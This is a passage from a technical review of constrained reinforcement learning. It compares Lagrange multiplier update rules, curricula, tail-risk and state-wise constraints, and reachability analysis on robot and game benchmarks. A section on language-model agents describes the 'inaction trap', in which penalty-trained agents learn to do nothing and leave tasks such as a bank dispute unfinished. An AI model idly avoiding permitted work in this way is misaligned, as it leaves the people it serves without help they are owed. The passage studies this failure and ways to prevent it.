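| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | **0.59 / 8.88** | 1.98 / 10.68 |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | **5.49 / 20.36** |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | **1,683 / 24.5** | 1,444 / 26.6 |
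| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | **1,713 / 347.5** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | **3,128 / 22.6** | 3,132 / 29.8 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410.2 | **3,400 / 381.7** | 4,089 / 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | **2,965 / 16.8** |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 / 283.8** | 2,940 / 315.4 | 3,366 / 387.0 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | **3,332 / 18.6** |
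| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | **2,727 / 323.5** | 2,204 / 376.7 |

No rule was best in every setting. Gradient updates met the cost limit in 12 of the 16 settings, while PID and the fixed multiplier each met it in 9. Among the rules that met the limit, gradient updates had the highest return in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three rules exceeded the limit, gradient updates by only 0.52.

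The effect of a tighter limit on return varied much more than the choice of rule would suggest. On PointGoal1 with gradient updates, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.8 to 6.6, or roughly one unit of return for each unit of cost avoided. On PointCircle1, the tighter limit made little difference, and with gradient updates the average return was slightly higher. On PointButton1 and PointPush1 at a limit of 10, the highest returns within the limit were 0.47 and 0.59, which represent very little progress on the task.

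The shapes of the frontiers explain much of this. The PointCircle1 frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. The PointButton1 frontier is close to a straight line. The Hopper frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true trade-off curve is concave, so it cannot become steeper as cost rises. Some of the measured Hopper policies must therefore earn less reward than is possible at their cost, unless the second steep section is an artefact of noise and smoothing.

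Results varied widely between runs. With the fixed multiplier, Ant's return at a limit of 25 was −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697. A rule that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that exceed it, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

They also recommend testing several limits per task, some where the frontier is steep and others where it is flat. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 50 and 150 for PointButton1. This is sensible because a ranking at one limit may not hold at another.

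The study used only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, so its results are weak evidence about PID control in general. That setting may also have raised the multiplier too slowly. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, PID training ended with an average cost of 27.47. If the multiplier changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, an excess that large throughout the run would have raised it from 1 to only about 4, below the fixed multiplier of 4.67 for that limit. Nearly all the runs also used PPO. A small test on PointCircle1 with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, produced a differently shaped frontier and a worse trade-off.

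### Steadier control of the cost

Zhang and colleagues replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method for systems that change in unknown ways. Unlike PID, ADRC adjusts the multiplier to lower the cost smoothly from its starting level to the limit, so a large early excess does not trigger an abrupt penalty. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and shifts in the policy, and corrects the multiplier for it.

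In a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals, PPO exceeded the cost limit during 81 percent of training when using gradient updates, 72 percent when using PID and 47 percent when using ADRC. PID and ADRC helped less with TD3, another standard algorithm, for which the figures were 75, 73 and 71 percent.

These figures describe training, but Zhang and colleagues also compared finished policies on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body with a speed limit. With PPO, ADRC lowered the cost from PID's 22.4 to 16.8 at almost the same return. With TRPO, an older relative of PPO, it raised the return from 28.7 to 36.3 and lowered the cost from 21.3 to 19.0. ADRC changes only the multiplier, so these gains bring policies closer to the curve without extending what is achievable. The policies may still be far from the curve, since Yu and colleagues report an average return of 116 on Swimmer at a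 cost of 20.4, although their five runs varied widely.

Yu and colleagues start from a different problem. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so the multiplier that minimises it is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when the cost is above it. Recomputing the best multiplier after every batch would make it jump between these extremes. Their method, structural dual adaptation, instead minimises

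τ log E[e^{(R − λC)/τ}] + λ(d − c) + λ² / (2β),

where R and C are the return and cost of an episode, c is the average cost, and τ and β are settings. The squared term makes the best multiplier change smoothly. The first term gives extra weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty, so their costs count for more.

The method tends to be cautious because the penalty can start before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode has the same cost c and the limit is d, the formula gives λ = β(2c − d). With a limit of 25 and the default β of 0.1, the multiplier λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5 and reaches 2.5 at the limit.

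In the Ant running task, the method reduced the share of updates with a cost above the limit from 38.7 percent with gradient updates to 6.7 percent, while the final return stayed almost the same (3,200 against 3,206). The multiplier's average change per update was more than ten times as large, and these quicker corrections kept the cost under better control.

On HASARD, structural dual adaptation was the only method that met the average budget in all 18 settings. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, it earned a reward of 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. This put it much closer than PID to the reward-cost trade-off curve. On the hardest level it was too conservative, earning 2.9 at a cost below 3 despite a budget of 50, while human players earned 9.0 at a cost of 31.4.

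### Flatter optima

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns but keeps the existing method of enforcing the limit. Before each update, it finds a small change to the network's weights that should make the policy perform worse. It computes the update direction at the altered weights, then applies it to the original ones. This favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights reduce performance only slightly.

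This makes training more pessimistic about rare actions. In a simplified example where action probabilities follow a bell curve, an action three standard deviations from the average has about 30 percent more influence on the update than usual if it turns out badly, and about 24 percent less if it turns out well.

Mani and colleagues added this step to CPO, CRPO, PID updates and Sauté RL. They tested the combinations on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with a limit of 10, and on two running tasks in which every fall counted as a violation. Over five seeds, the combinations improved safety, return or both on all four tasks. For PID updates, the gain held at every starting multiplier they tried, which suggests that SHAPO moves the empirical frontier outwards rather than picking a different point on it. The true frontier does not change, but training gets closer to it. However, they tuned SHAPO's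 own settings while keeping those of the original methods fixed, so some of the gain could come from the extra tuning.

### Adjusting the multiplier at deployment

A multiplier is normally used only during training, but Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, keep one active while the trained agent works on a new task. Their agent is a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to imitate recorded histories of a teacher searching for a hidden task and then carrying it out. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts by using its own growing history as input. They add A-Lag, which predicts the immediate cost of each action, multiplies the action's probability by e^{−λĉ}, where λ is the multiplier and ĉ is the predicted cost, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After each episode,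 λ rises if the cost was over budget and falls if it was under.

Across five sets of tasks, A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without it, but its final return was lower in four, by 18 percent in Ant and by 5 to 7 percent in the other three. It did not both exceed the budget less often and earn a higher final return in any of the five. A-Lag seems mostly to give up return for lower cost, with little sign that it improves the trade-off itself.

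A-Lag can also exceed the budget. The multiplier starts at zero, so it offers no protection in the first episode, and the cost prediction covers only the next step. In Ant, episodes exceeded the budget half as often with A-Lag as without it (18 percent compared with 36 percent), but by about twice as much (12 units instead of 6), so the average excess over all episodes was about the same.

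## Staying safe by not completing the task

An agent that breaks no rules but doesn't finish the task may be doing the best its safety limit allows, may have learned badly, or may only need more time. The violation rate can be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit: no policy within the limit completes the task often | Relax the limit, or compute the best feasible policy | Change the limit or the equipment, or accept the waiting |
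| Training failure: a better feasible policy exists | Produce a policy that meets the same limit and succeeds more often | Change the training |
| Timeout: the agent makes progress but too slowly | Run the same policy in longer episodes | Extend the deadline or find a faster policy |

### Tests for each cause

The only conclusive way to show that training has failed is to produce a better policy, whether through a different algorithm, a hand-written controller or a lucky training run. On DoggoGoal1, CPPO-PID and PCPO produced nearly motionless robots, and CPO's better policy proved that this was a training failure.

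In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which constrained agents missed more than half of the achievable reward because of a setting with no direct connection to safety. CRAX is a suite of simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors, so training runs can be repeated quickly with new settings. In its Point Push task, a robot pushes a block into goal areas while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Three constrained versions of PPO earned rewards of 25 to 34 when the clip, which restricts how far one update can change the probability of an action, was set to 0.3. Lowering the clip to 0.1 raised the rewards to 81 or 82. For the two versions that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, the cost stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in nearly every configuration tested.

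Failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists. To show that the safety limit is causing the low completion rate, the designer needs an upper bound on the success of policies that meet the limit. In a small problem with known probabilities, linear programming gives the best feasible policy exactly, and the dual function D(λ) gives a bound for any multiplier λ. A neural network trained on the penalised reward may fall short of that reward's true maximum, so its score is not a reliable upper bound.

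Relaxing the limit is easier but less conclusive. If success stays at zero under a much looser limit, the limit is probably not the main obstacle. If success rises, the looser limit may have made successful policies feasible, or it may only have made them easier to find. To find out which, the designer can start from the successful policy and tighten the limit again. If the policy still succeeds at the original limit, the original run was a training failure.

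A success rate of exactly zero is suspicious under any average limit above zero. If waiting doesn't count toward the limit and the task is possible, an agent can attempt the task in a small share of episodes and wait in the rest, as in the crossing example. This argument doesn't apply when the limit is zero, because waiting every time can then be the best policy.

To check whether a robot fails only because it runs out of time, the designer can run the policy in longer episodes without retraining it. If the robot now reaches the goal, it was slow rather than stuck going back and forth. Longer episodes also give the robot more chances to break a rule, so the designer has to measure the violation rate again. The causes of failure can overlap, since a robot may time out because every safe route is too slow or because training didn't find a faster one.

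*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) reports that CPO needed more samples to learn as the cost limit fell. A comparison that stops every run after the same number of steps can therefore overstate how much strict limits reduce task performance.

### How early penalties stop exploration

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so its first attempts at a dangerous task mostly end badly. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for an accident and 0 for staying near the start. If random behaviour reaches the goal in 2 percent of episodes and causes an accident in 60 percent, the average reward for setting out is 0.02 − 0.60 = −0.58, so the agent learns that staying put is better. A skilled policy might reach the goal in 95 percent of episodes and have accidents in 3 percent, for an average reward of 0.92, but the agent can only discover this by continuing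 to practise.

The estimate of −0.58 was accurate for the random policy that produced it. It becomes wrong as the agent improves, but an agent that stays put doesn't improve or collect the experience that would correct the estimate. Neural networks can make this worse, because updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. A penalty near a hazard can therefore lower the estimated value of safe states too.

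Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed this process in Island Navigation, a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only the goal earns a reward. They used four versions of the island with different starts, goals and water squares, so that the agent could not just memorise a route. The agent saw an image of the whole grid and learned with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future return from taking each action in a given state (the action's Q-value).

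The agent explored at first, but its Q-values soon became low everywhere, with little difference between risky and safe squares. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. It had no action for staying still, so this was the closest it could come to waiting. When Mani and colleagues also gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, it learned low values for squares next to water and high values for squares three steps away. It kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

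They found a more extreme case with a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen costs 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the cost limit is the largest permitted drop rate. As they lowered the limit, CPO dropped the pen less often but became worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, the hand stopped moving.

A limit of one drop per hundred episodes may be too strict for a good success rate, but if a motionless hand doesn't drop the pen, it could still attempt the rotation in a small share of episodes and stay within the limit. Complete stillness therefore suggests a failure in training, at least in part. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 for their main experiments on this task because the policy learned nothing at a limit of zero.

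*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) describes a similar problem in teams of agents, where global penalties respond only after a violation and often suppress exploration.

### Primacy bias and missing experience

Mani and colleagues attribute part of this behaviour to primacy bias, which means overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues introduced the term in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with SAC. They collected only 100 data points, updated the networks on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

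In a second experiment, they made an agent fail by updating it nine times per step instead of once. They then gave all the data it had collected to a fresh agent, which quickly learned to run well. The data was adequate, but the failed agent could not learn from it.

An agent that stops exploring may have a different problem, because its data may contain hardly any successful attempts. Mani and colleagues also note that early penalties discourage exploration and make the data less varied. The experiment with a fresh agent suggests a way to distinguish the two problems. If a new network trained on the old agent's data learns the task, the problem was in the old network. If the new network also learns to stay put, the data probably lack what a network needs to learn the task.

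This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's weights while keeping the stored data, which raised SAC's typical score across simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. When Mani and colleagues tried resets with DQN in a safety task, failures during training rose significantly and performance did not improve much. A reset agent has to relearn what is dangerous, and the reset adds no successful attempts to its data.

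The explanation of primacy bias has also changed. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of why networks lose the ability to learn, describes a shift from early overfitting to measurable causes, such as dead neurons, which no longer respond to any input. Low success under a strict limit is not enough to establish primacy bias under either explanation.

### Adding an estimate of nearby danger

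Distance to danger is rarely known in advance, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every visited state with the number of steps until the agent next incurred a cost. If the agent incurred no further cost, the label is the maximum horizon, which was 40 steps in most tasks. The network learns to predict the probability of each range of steps, and the policy receives this prediction as part of its state. The prediction helps the policy learn which states are close to danger, but it does not block any action.

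The network learns from the agent's recent experience under several policies, including the current one. In tests, a version that learned only from the current policy helped less, and a single estimate of the current policy's risk did not help at all.

The table shows the results for SafeMetaDrive, a driving simulator in which any collision incurs a cost and the cost limit is 1. TRPO-PID adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with PID updates. The numbers are averages over five runs.

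| Method | Success rate, original | Success rate, with estimate | Total training cost, original | Total training cost, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.088 | 0.47 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.076 | 0.12 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| Sauté RL | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 0.22 | 0.53 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

The gains for CPO and CRPO are large, but the runs varied widely. CPO's success rate with the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.34. The gains for TRPO-PID and Sauté RL are small compared with the variation between runs.

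These costs are totals over all of training, so they do not show how safely the final policies drove. CPO's original policy failed in about 91 percent of drives, but this is not evidence of safe non-completion, because the policy could have failed by stopping, driving too slowly or crashing. The results do show that the extra information let agents learn more of the task with less harm during training.

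The method also improved CPO on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10. The return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, and the cost rate over training fell from 0.0161 to 0.0149 per step. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the average cost was still 14.9 per episode, well above the limit.

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can make a dangerous state look safe. At the start of a long one-way track towards a hazard, the hazard is still many steps away, but the agent may already be unable to avoid it.

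### The inaction trap in language-model agents

Penalties can have the same effect on language models that carry out tasks. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this the inaction trap. It studies a common training method in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt's score differs from the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. With a penalty for bad actions, the failed attempts' scores differ only by how many bad actions each contains, so the easiest way to score higher is to do nothing.

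In their tests, training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. They recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and penalising specific bad actions, such as deleting a database. They advise never penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by doing nothing. They also reward the permitted alternative to each bad action, and provide a few demonstrations so that the model encounters that alternative early in training.

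On TerminalBench, where agents work by typing computer commands, the penalty cut a small model's harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model had not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 without the penalty. Its success rate was 9.7 percent with the penalty and 12.2 percent without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Because both rates are so low, the test is a poor measure of how much the penalty reduces the success rate of an agent that can usually do the task. On easier simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

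Li and Shi chose rules that an agent can follow without giving up the task, such as checking a precondition before acting. Their results therefore show that good training can prevent needless inaction, but they provide less evidence about tasks in which safety and success conflict.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

Doing nothing can be a good choice when an agent cannot act safely. A delivery robot that stays at the kerb can try again later or wait for a person to help, whereas a serious collision may be impossible to undo. Inaction is also easy to predict, and in the pen task, leaving the pen unturned harms nobody.

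In other settings, stopping is dangerous, such as when a car stops in a traffic lane or a walking robot freezes mid-stride. The danger depends on where the agent stops, since a car that never leaves its parking space poses much less risk than one stopped in a junction. If other drivers hit the stopped car in 3 percent of episodes and the limit is 2 percent, waiting there violates the safety constraint. A suitable fallback would be a manoeuvre such as pulling over, which designers have to build and test like any other behaviour.

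The cost function determines whether training discourages a car from stopping dangerously in traffic. If the function counts only collisions that the car causes by driving into something, such a stop can add no cost, even when another vehicle hits the car from behind. Counting every collision would include those crashes. Blocking unsafe actions can also leave an agent stalled in a dangerous place.

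Failing to complete a task can also harm people. Li and Shi describe an agent that phones a bank to resolve a billing dispute. If the agent never called, it would break no rules about calling hours or authentication, but the customer might keep paying a wrongful charge. In the crossing example, always waiting does more total harm than always taking the detour if each missed crossing is more than a tenth as bad as a collision.

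Designers can account for this harm by penalizing every unfinished episode or by requiring a minimum success rate. There may be no policy that meets both the minimum success rate and the safety limit, in which case somebody has to decide which requirement to relax. That seems better than accepting whatever trade-off the training algorithm produces. Inaction is a reasonable fallback where the stopped state is safe and somebody can take over before the delay causes harm. A low violation rate alone does not establish either condition.

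### Introducing the limit gradually

If early penalties stop an agent from learning, one remedy is to start with milder ones. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests that a lower initial weight on cost allows more early exploration and may lead to a higher final reward, while a higher weight brings the cost to its target sooner.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, relax the cost limit during training. They trained a simulated car to press buttons, using CPO for 10 million steps. The limit could be loose for the first 95 percent of training but had to be at its final value for the last 5 percent. They tried three fixed schedules for tightening the limit, and an adaptive one that lowered it only once the agent's return and cost had stabilised. All four produced a higher return than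 training at the strict limit throughout, at a similar final cost, and the adaptive schedule worked best.

Other curricula, or planned sequences of training tasks, teach the task before adding the constraints. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) reports that this order helped most when the constraints had a large weight and conflicted with the task, because it kept agents from satisfying the constraints without completing the task. It made no difference when the agent could not learn the task in the first place. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) uses the same order, first training an agent to reach a final state and then gradually adding limits on the states it may pass through.

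Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, show why introducing a limit gradually can speed up learning. Their example is a tree with H levels, where the agent turns left or right at each level and only the leftmost endpoint is within the cost budget. An agent that turns at random reaches that endpoint with probability 1/2^H, so it needs 2^H attempts on average to earn its first reward.

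The curriculum starts with a budget that permits the half of the endpoints with the lowest costs. Half of the random attempts now succeed, and all of them start with a left turn, so the agent learns the first turn. The agent then learns the second turn under a tighter budget, and so on. Each of the H stages needs a number of attempts that grows roughly as H², so the total grows roughly as H³. For a tree with 20 levels, 2^H is about a million and H³ is 8,000, although the H³ figure leaves out a constant factor.

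They also trained a small language model to solve arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers within a strict length limit. With the curriculum, 74 percent of its answers were correct and within the limit, compared with 61 percent when the strict limit applied throughout training. Training without a limit gave 91 percent accuracy, but every answer was too long. The curriculum recovered 13 of the 30 percentage points lost under strict training. The remaining 17 could be an unavoidable effect of requiring short answers or a further training failure. Answers that were too long earned nothing but brought no extra penalty, so this experiment concerns missing rewards.

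Loosening a limit allows more harm during training, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on real hardware. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) keeps the limit at zero and changes the tasks instead. The method starts with goals that the agent can reach at low cost, then favours goals that bring high reward, and then moves towards the goals the designer cares about. An earlier curriculum method ignored cost and placed intermediate goals inside hazards, so the agent had to either enter the hazards or stay away from the goals.

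In a maze and two robot tasks, the curriculum method reached zero cost and the highest median success rate. It also had the lowest excess cost during training of any method that achieved both. The same constrained algorithm did not reliably find such policies without a curriculum. The curriculum results show that these tasks can be completed within the zero-cost limit. The method requires a designer who can move the goals during training.

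Curricula do not always help. Tomilin and colleagues tested two kinds on the hardest versions of four CRAX tasks. One moved through the difficulty levels in order, and the other trained without a cost limit for the first half of training, then applied a constrained algorithm. Neither helped in Point Goal. In Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must step around hazards, both improved on direct training, which produced over-conservative policies that left much of the cost budget unused. In a robot arm task, increasing the difficulty gradually helped all but one method. Starting from an unconstrained policy left all but one above the cost limit, which suggests that unsafe behavior learned early in training can be hard to remove.

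## Average budgets, hard limits and unavoidable risk

Most of the experiments described so far limit the average cost per episode. Under such a limit, an agent can offset a dangerous episode with several harmless ones. That may be acceptable when the cost is wear on a machine, but not when it is injury. Stricter constraints remove some or all of this freedom, but usually lower the return.

### Four forms of constraint

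Let C be the total cost of one episode, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The main forms of constraint are:

- Expected total cost: E[C] ≤ d, the usual CMDP limit.
- Tail risk: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes.
- Probability of any violation: P(C > 0) ≤ δ.
- State-wise rule: with probability 1, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

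The exact formula for tail risk is

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

The best z is the cost that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest. With α = 1, the formula gives the expected cost. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the highest possible cost, and the cost limit becomes a budget for every episode, as in Sauté RL.

The two policies below both meet a limit of 25 on expected cost, but the other forms treat them differently.

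| Policy | Expected cost | Average of worst tenth | Probability of any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, otherwise none | 25 | 250 | 10% |
| 20 unsafe steps in every episode | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Only the steady policy meets a limit of 25 on the worst tenth, and only the erratic one meets a 10 percent limit on the probability of any violation. Neither policy satisfies the state-wise rule.

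For the same d, a tail-risk limit is at least as strict as an expected-cost limit, because the worst episodes cost at least as much as the average one. An expected-cost limit also bounds the probability of a violation, but only if the limit is below 1. P(C > 0) never exceeds E[C], so a limit of 0.10 keeps the violation probability to at most 10 percent, while a limit of 25 puts no bound on it. Wachi and colleagues note that the violation probability is hard to optimise directly, and that some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead.

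When the limit is zero and costs are never negative, all four forms are equivalent, because the average cost can only be zero if practically every episode has zero cost. If safe steps can have negative costs, those can offset the cost of violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives the example of a cost that alternates between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes. The total is zero, although the agent breaks the rule in half of the episodes. The paper therefore adds up only the positive costs.

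### The crossing example under each constraint

In the crossing example, the detour succeeds in 50 percent of episodes with a 5 percent risk of collision, and the shortcut succeeds in 60 percent with a 40 percent risk.

| Constraint | Best policy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions, or probability of any collision, at most 0.10 | Detour 6/7, shortcut 1/7 | 51.4% |
| No single choice of route with a collision risk above 0.10 | Always detour | 50% |
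| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes at most 0.10 | Detour 20%, wait 80% | 10% |
| Collisions impossible | Always wait | 0% |

Limiting the risk of each choice to 0.10 lowers success by only 1.4 percentage points and prevents the robot from ever taking the shortcut, which has a 40 percent risk. The difference is much larger at a limit of 0.02, where the average limit still allows a 20 percent success rate but the limit on each choice means the robot can only wait.

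The tail-risk limit is severe here because every collision has a cost of exactly 1. For the worst tenth of episodes to average 0.10, only a tenth of them can contain a collision, which is 1 percent of all episodes. When an episode's cost can only be 0 or 1, a tail-risk limit amounts to a tighter average limit. It adds something new only when episode costs can take more than two values.

Every route across the yard carries some risk, so no training method can teach a robot to cross it with no risk of collision. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, argue that the right constraint depends on the application. A driverless car can't be perfectly safe, because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect, so the aim is to reduce unsafe behaviour as far as possible. Nuclear reactor control, by contrast, leaves no margin for error.

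### Training with a limit of zero

Even where a harmless way to do the task exists, training may not find it. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained standard constrained algorithms on a Safety Gym task with a cost limit of zero, and none learned a violation-free policy. They attribute this to the cost signal, which is 1 after a dangerous action and 0 otherwise, so an agent that stopped taking dangerous actions would also stop receiving information about danger. Their remedy is a hand-designed danger score that rises when the agent approaches an obstacle quickly, before any collision. With this score, the final policies had no violations in any of their test environments.

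HASARD, the benchmark of first-person tasks built on the video game Doom, shows the opposite failure. In its default (soft) setting, an agent can incur costs up to a budget. In the hard setting, a violation ends the episode or erases the agent's progress. For example, touching lava in Volcanic Venture kills the agent. In Armament Burden, an overloaded agent drops every weapon it has collected, whereas in the soft setting it only slows down.

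The table gives average rewards on the easiest level over five runs. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier with gradient updates, and plain PPO ignores cost.

| Task | Job | PPO-Lagrangian, soft | PPO-Lagrangian, hard | Plain PPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons without overloading | 7.51 | 0.01 | 13.97 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items without touching lava | 42.40 | 1.15 | 15.47 |
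| Remedy Rush | Collect health items and avoid poison | 36.37 | 0.01 | 18.09 |
| Collateral Damage | Hit distant targets without harming bystanders | 29.09 | 0.15 | 10.12 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave without harmful falls | 147.24 | 194.4 | 38.40 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels without harming anyone | 21.49 | 0.03 | 3.73 |

Under hard constraints, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid the costs, and they attribute the low rewards to penalties that discourage exploration. An agent can also avoid costs by standing still, so this design alone doesn't prove that better policies exist. Armament Burden offers stronger evidence, because a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward earned 5.19 there at an average cost of 0.03. Each overload costs 10, so this agent overloaded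 itself about three times in a thousand episodes.

Precipice Plunge was the exception, and PPO-Lagrangian earned more there than in the soft setting. This is probably because the agent can earn reward safely from the start. It descends a staircase whose steps are a quarter of the height that causes damage, and it earns reward for every bit of depth. Plain PPO leapt into the cave and lost the rest of the episode. Tomilin and colleagues write that the PPO-Lagrangian agent reached the bottom without falling once, but its average cost of 0.65 means that some episodes included a harmful fall.

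A heavy fixed penalty can keep an agent from earning any reward in the soft setting too. In Remedy Rush, as the weight on cost rose from 0.1 to 0.5, 1 and 2, reward fell from 94.94 to 57.04, 18.30 and 0.00, and cost fell from 50.49 to 0.03.

Training first on easier versions of a task can prevent some of this caution. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, PPO with PID updates earned 6.65 after 300 million steps of direct training, and 18.82 after the same number of steps spent working up through the three levels. The average cost stayed within the budget of 5 both times. Tomilin and colleagues suggest lowering the budget gradually to zero for the hard setting, but did not test this.

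An agent that starts without knowing what is dangerous can't avoid all harm while learning. For problems with a simple linear structure, Wei and colleagues prove that the total violation over K episodes must grow at least in proportion to √K in the worst case, and their algorithm matches this rate. The total keeps growing even though the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm tries risky-looking actions early to find out quickly which ones are unsafe. Their analysis assumes that every state offers at least one safe action, which is false when, for example, a car is moving too fast and is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it.

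### Reachability and the feasible set

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and is 30 metres away. If its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second, it needs at least 40 metres to stop. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is unavoidable.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, identifies such states in advance. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used approaches to reinforcement learning with hard constraints. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive in states that break the rule and zero or negative in all others. The value function for safety is the worst violation that lies ahead:

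V^π(s) = max over t of h(s_t), starting from s and following policy π.

V*(s) is the lowest value any policy can achieve from state s. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if no violation lies ahead, the value measures how close the agent will come to one.

For the car, let h be how far it has travelled past the wall's position, so that h is negative before the wall. Full braking gives the lowest possible value, which is V* = v²/10 − x for speed v and distance x. At 30 metres, V* is +10, because the car needs 10 metres more than it has. At 50 metres, V* is −10, because the car can stop 10 metres short. The feasible set contains every state with V* ≤ 0, from which at least one policy can keep the rule forever. (This is a set of states, not of feasible policies.)

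If each action has only one possible outcome, an agent can learn V* from experience with the equation

V*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V*(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Learning carries the warning backwards from the crash to the states that lead to it. The agent can then tell that an action is dangerous before the harm happens.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combines this value function with reward. Inside the feasible set, the agent maximises return without breaking the rule. Outside it, the agent ignores reward and minimises the worst violation. The car at 50 metres can hold its speed for another 10 metres before it must brake. The car at 30 metres should brake immediately so that it hits the wall at 10 metres per second instead of 20.

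The reachability rule can avoid a permanent trade-off between reward and cost. With a single Lagrange multiplier, a unit of cost carries the same penalty everywhere, so enough reward can outweigh any harm, and even a small risk lowers the score. Under the reachability rule, the agent maximises reward among the actions that the safety constraint allows. If a car can stop 10 metres short of an obstacle, staying 100 metres away does not improve its safety under the rule, so the constraint gives it no further reason to avoid the task.

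However, the rule doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task. If waiting is harmless, the robot at the edge of the yard is in the feasible set whether or not it can cross safely. Researchers have extended reachability to tasks with goals, including those written in temporal logic.

Strict rules are also difficult to apply when outcomes are random. In the crossing example, the robot could collide on either route, so a strict rule would keep it waiting. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces RESPO, which estimates the probability of a violation in random environments. RESPO's feasible set still contains only states from which the policy never breaks the rule.

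### When the learned set is wrong

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge. If the learned set is too small, the agent gives up safe ways to do the task. If it includes unsafe states, the agent pursues reward where it should be avoiding harm.

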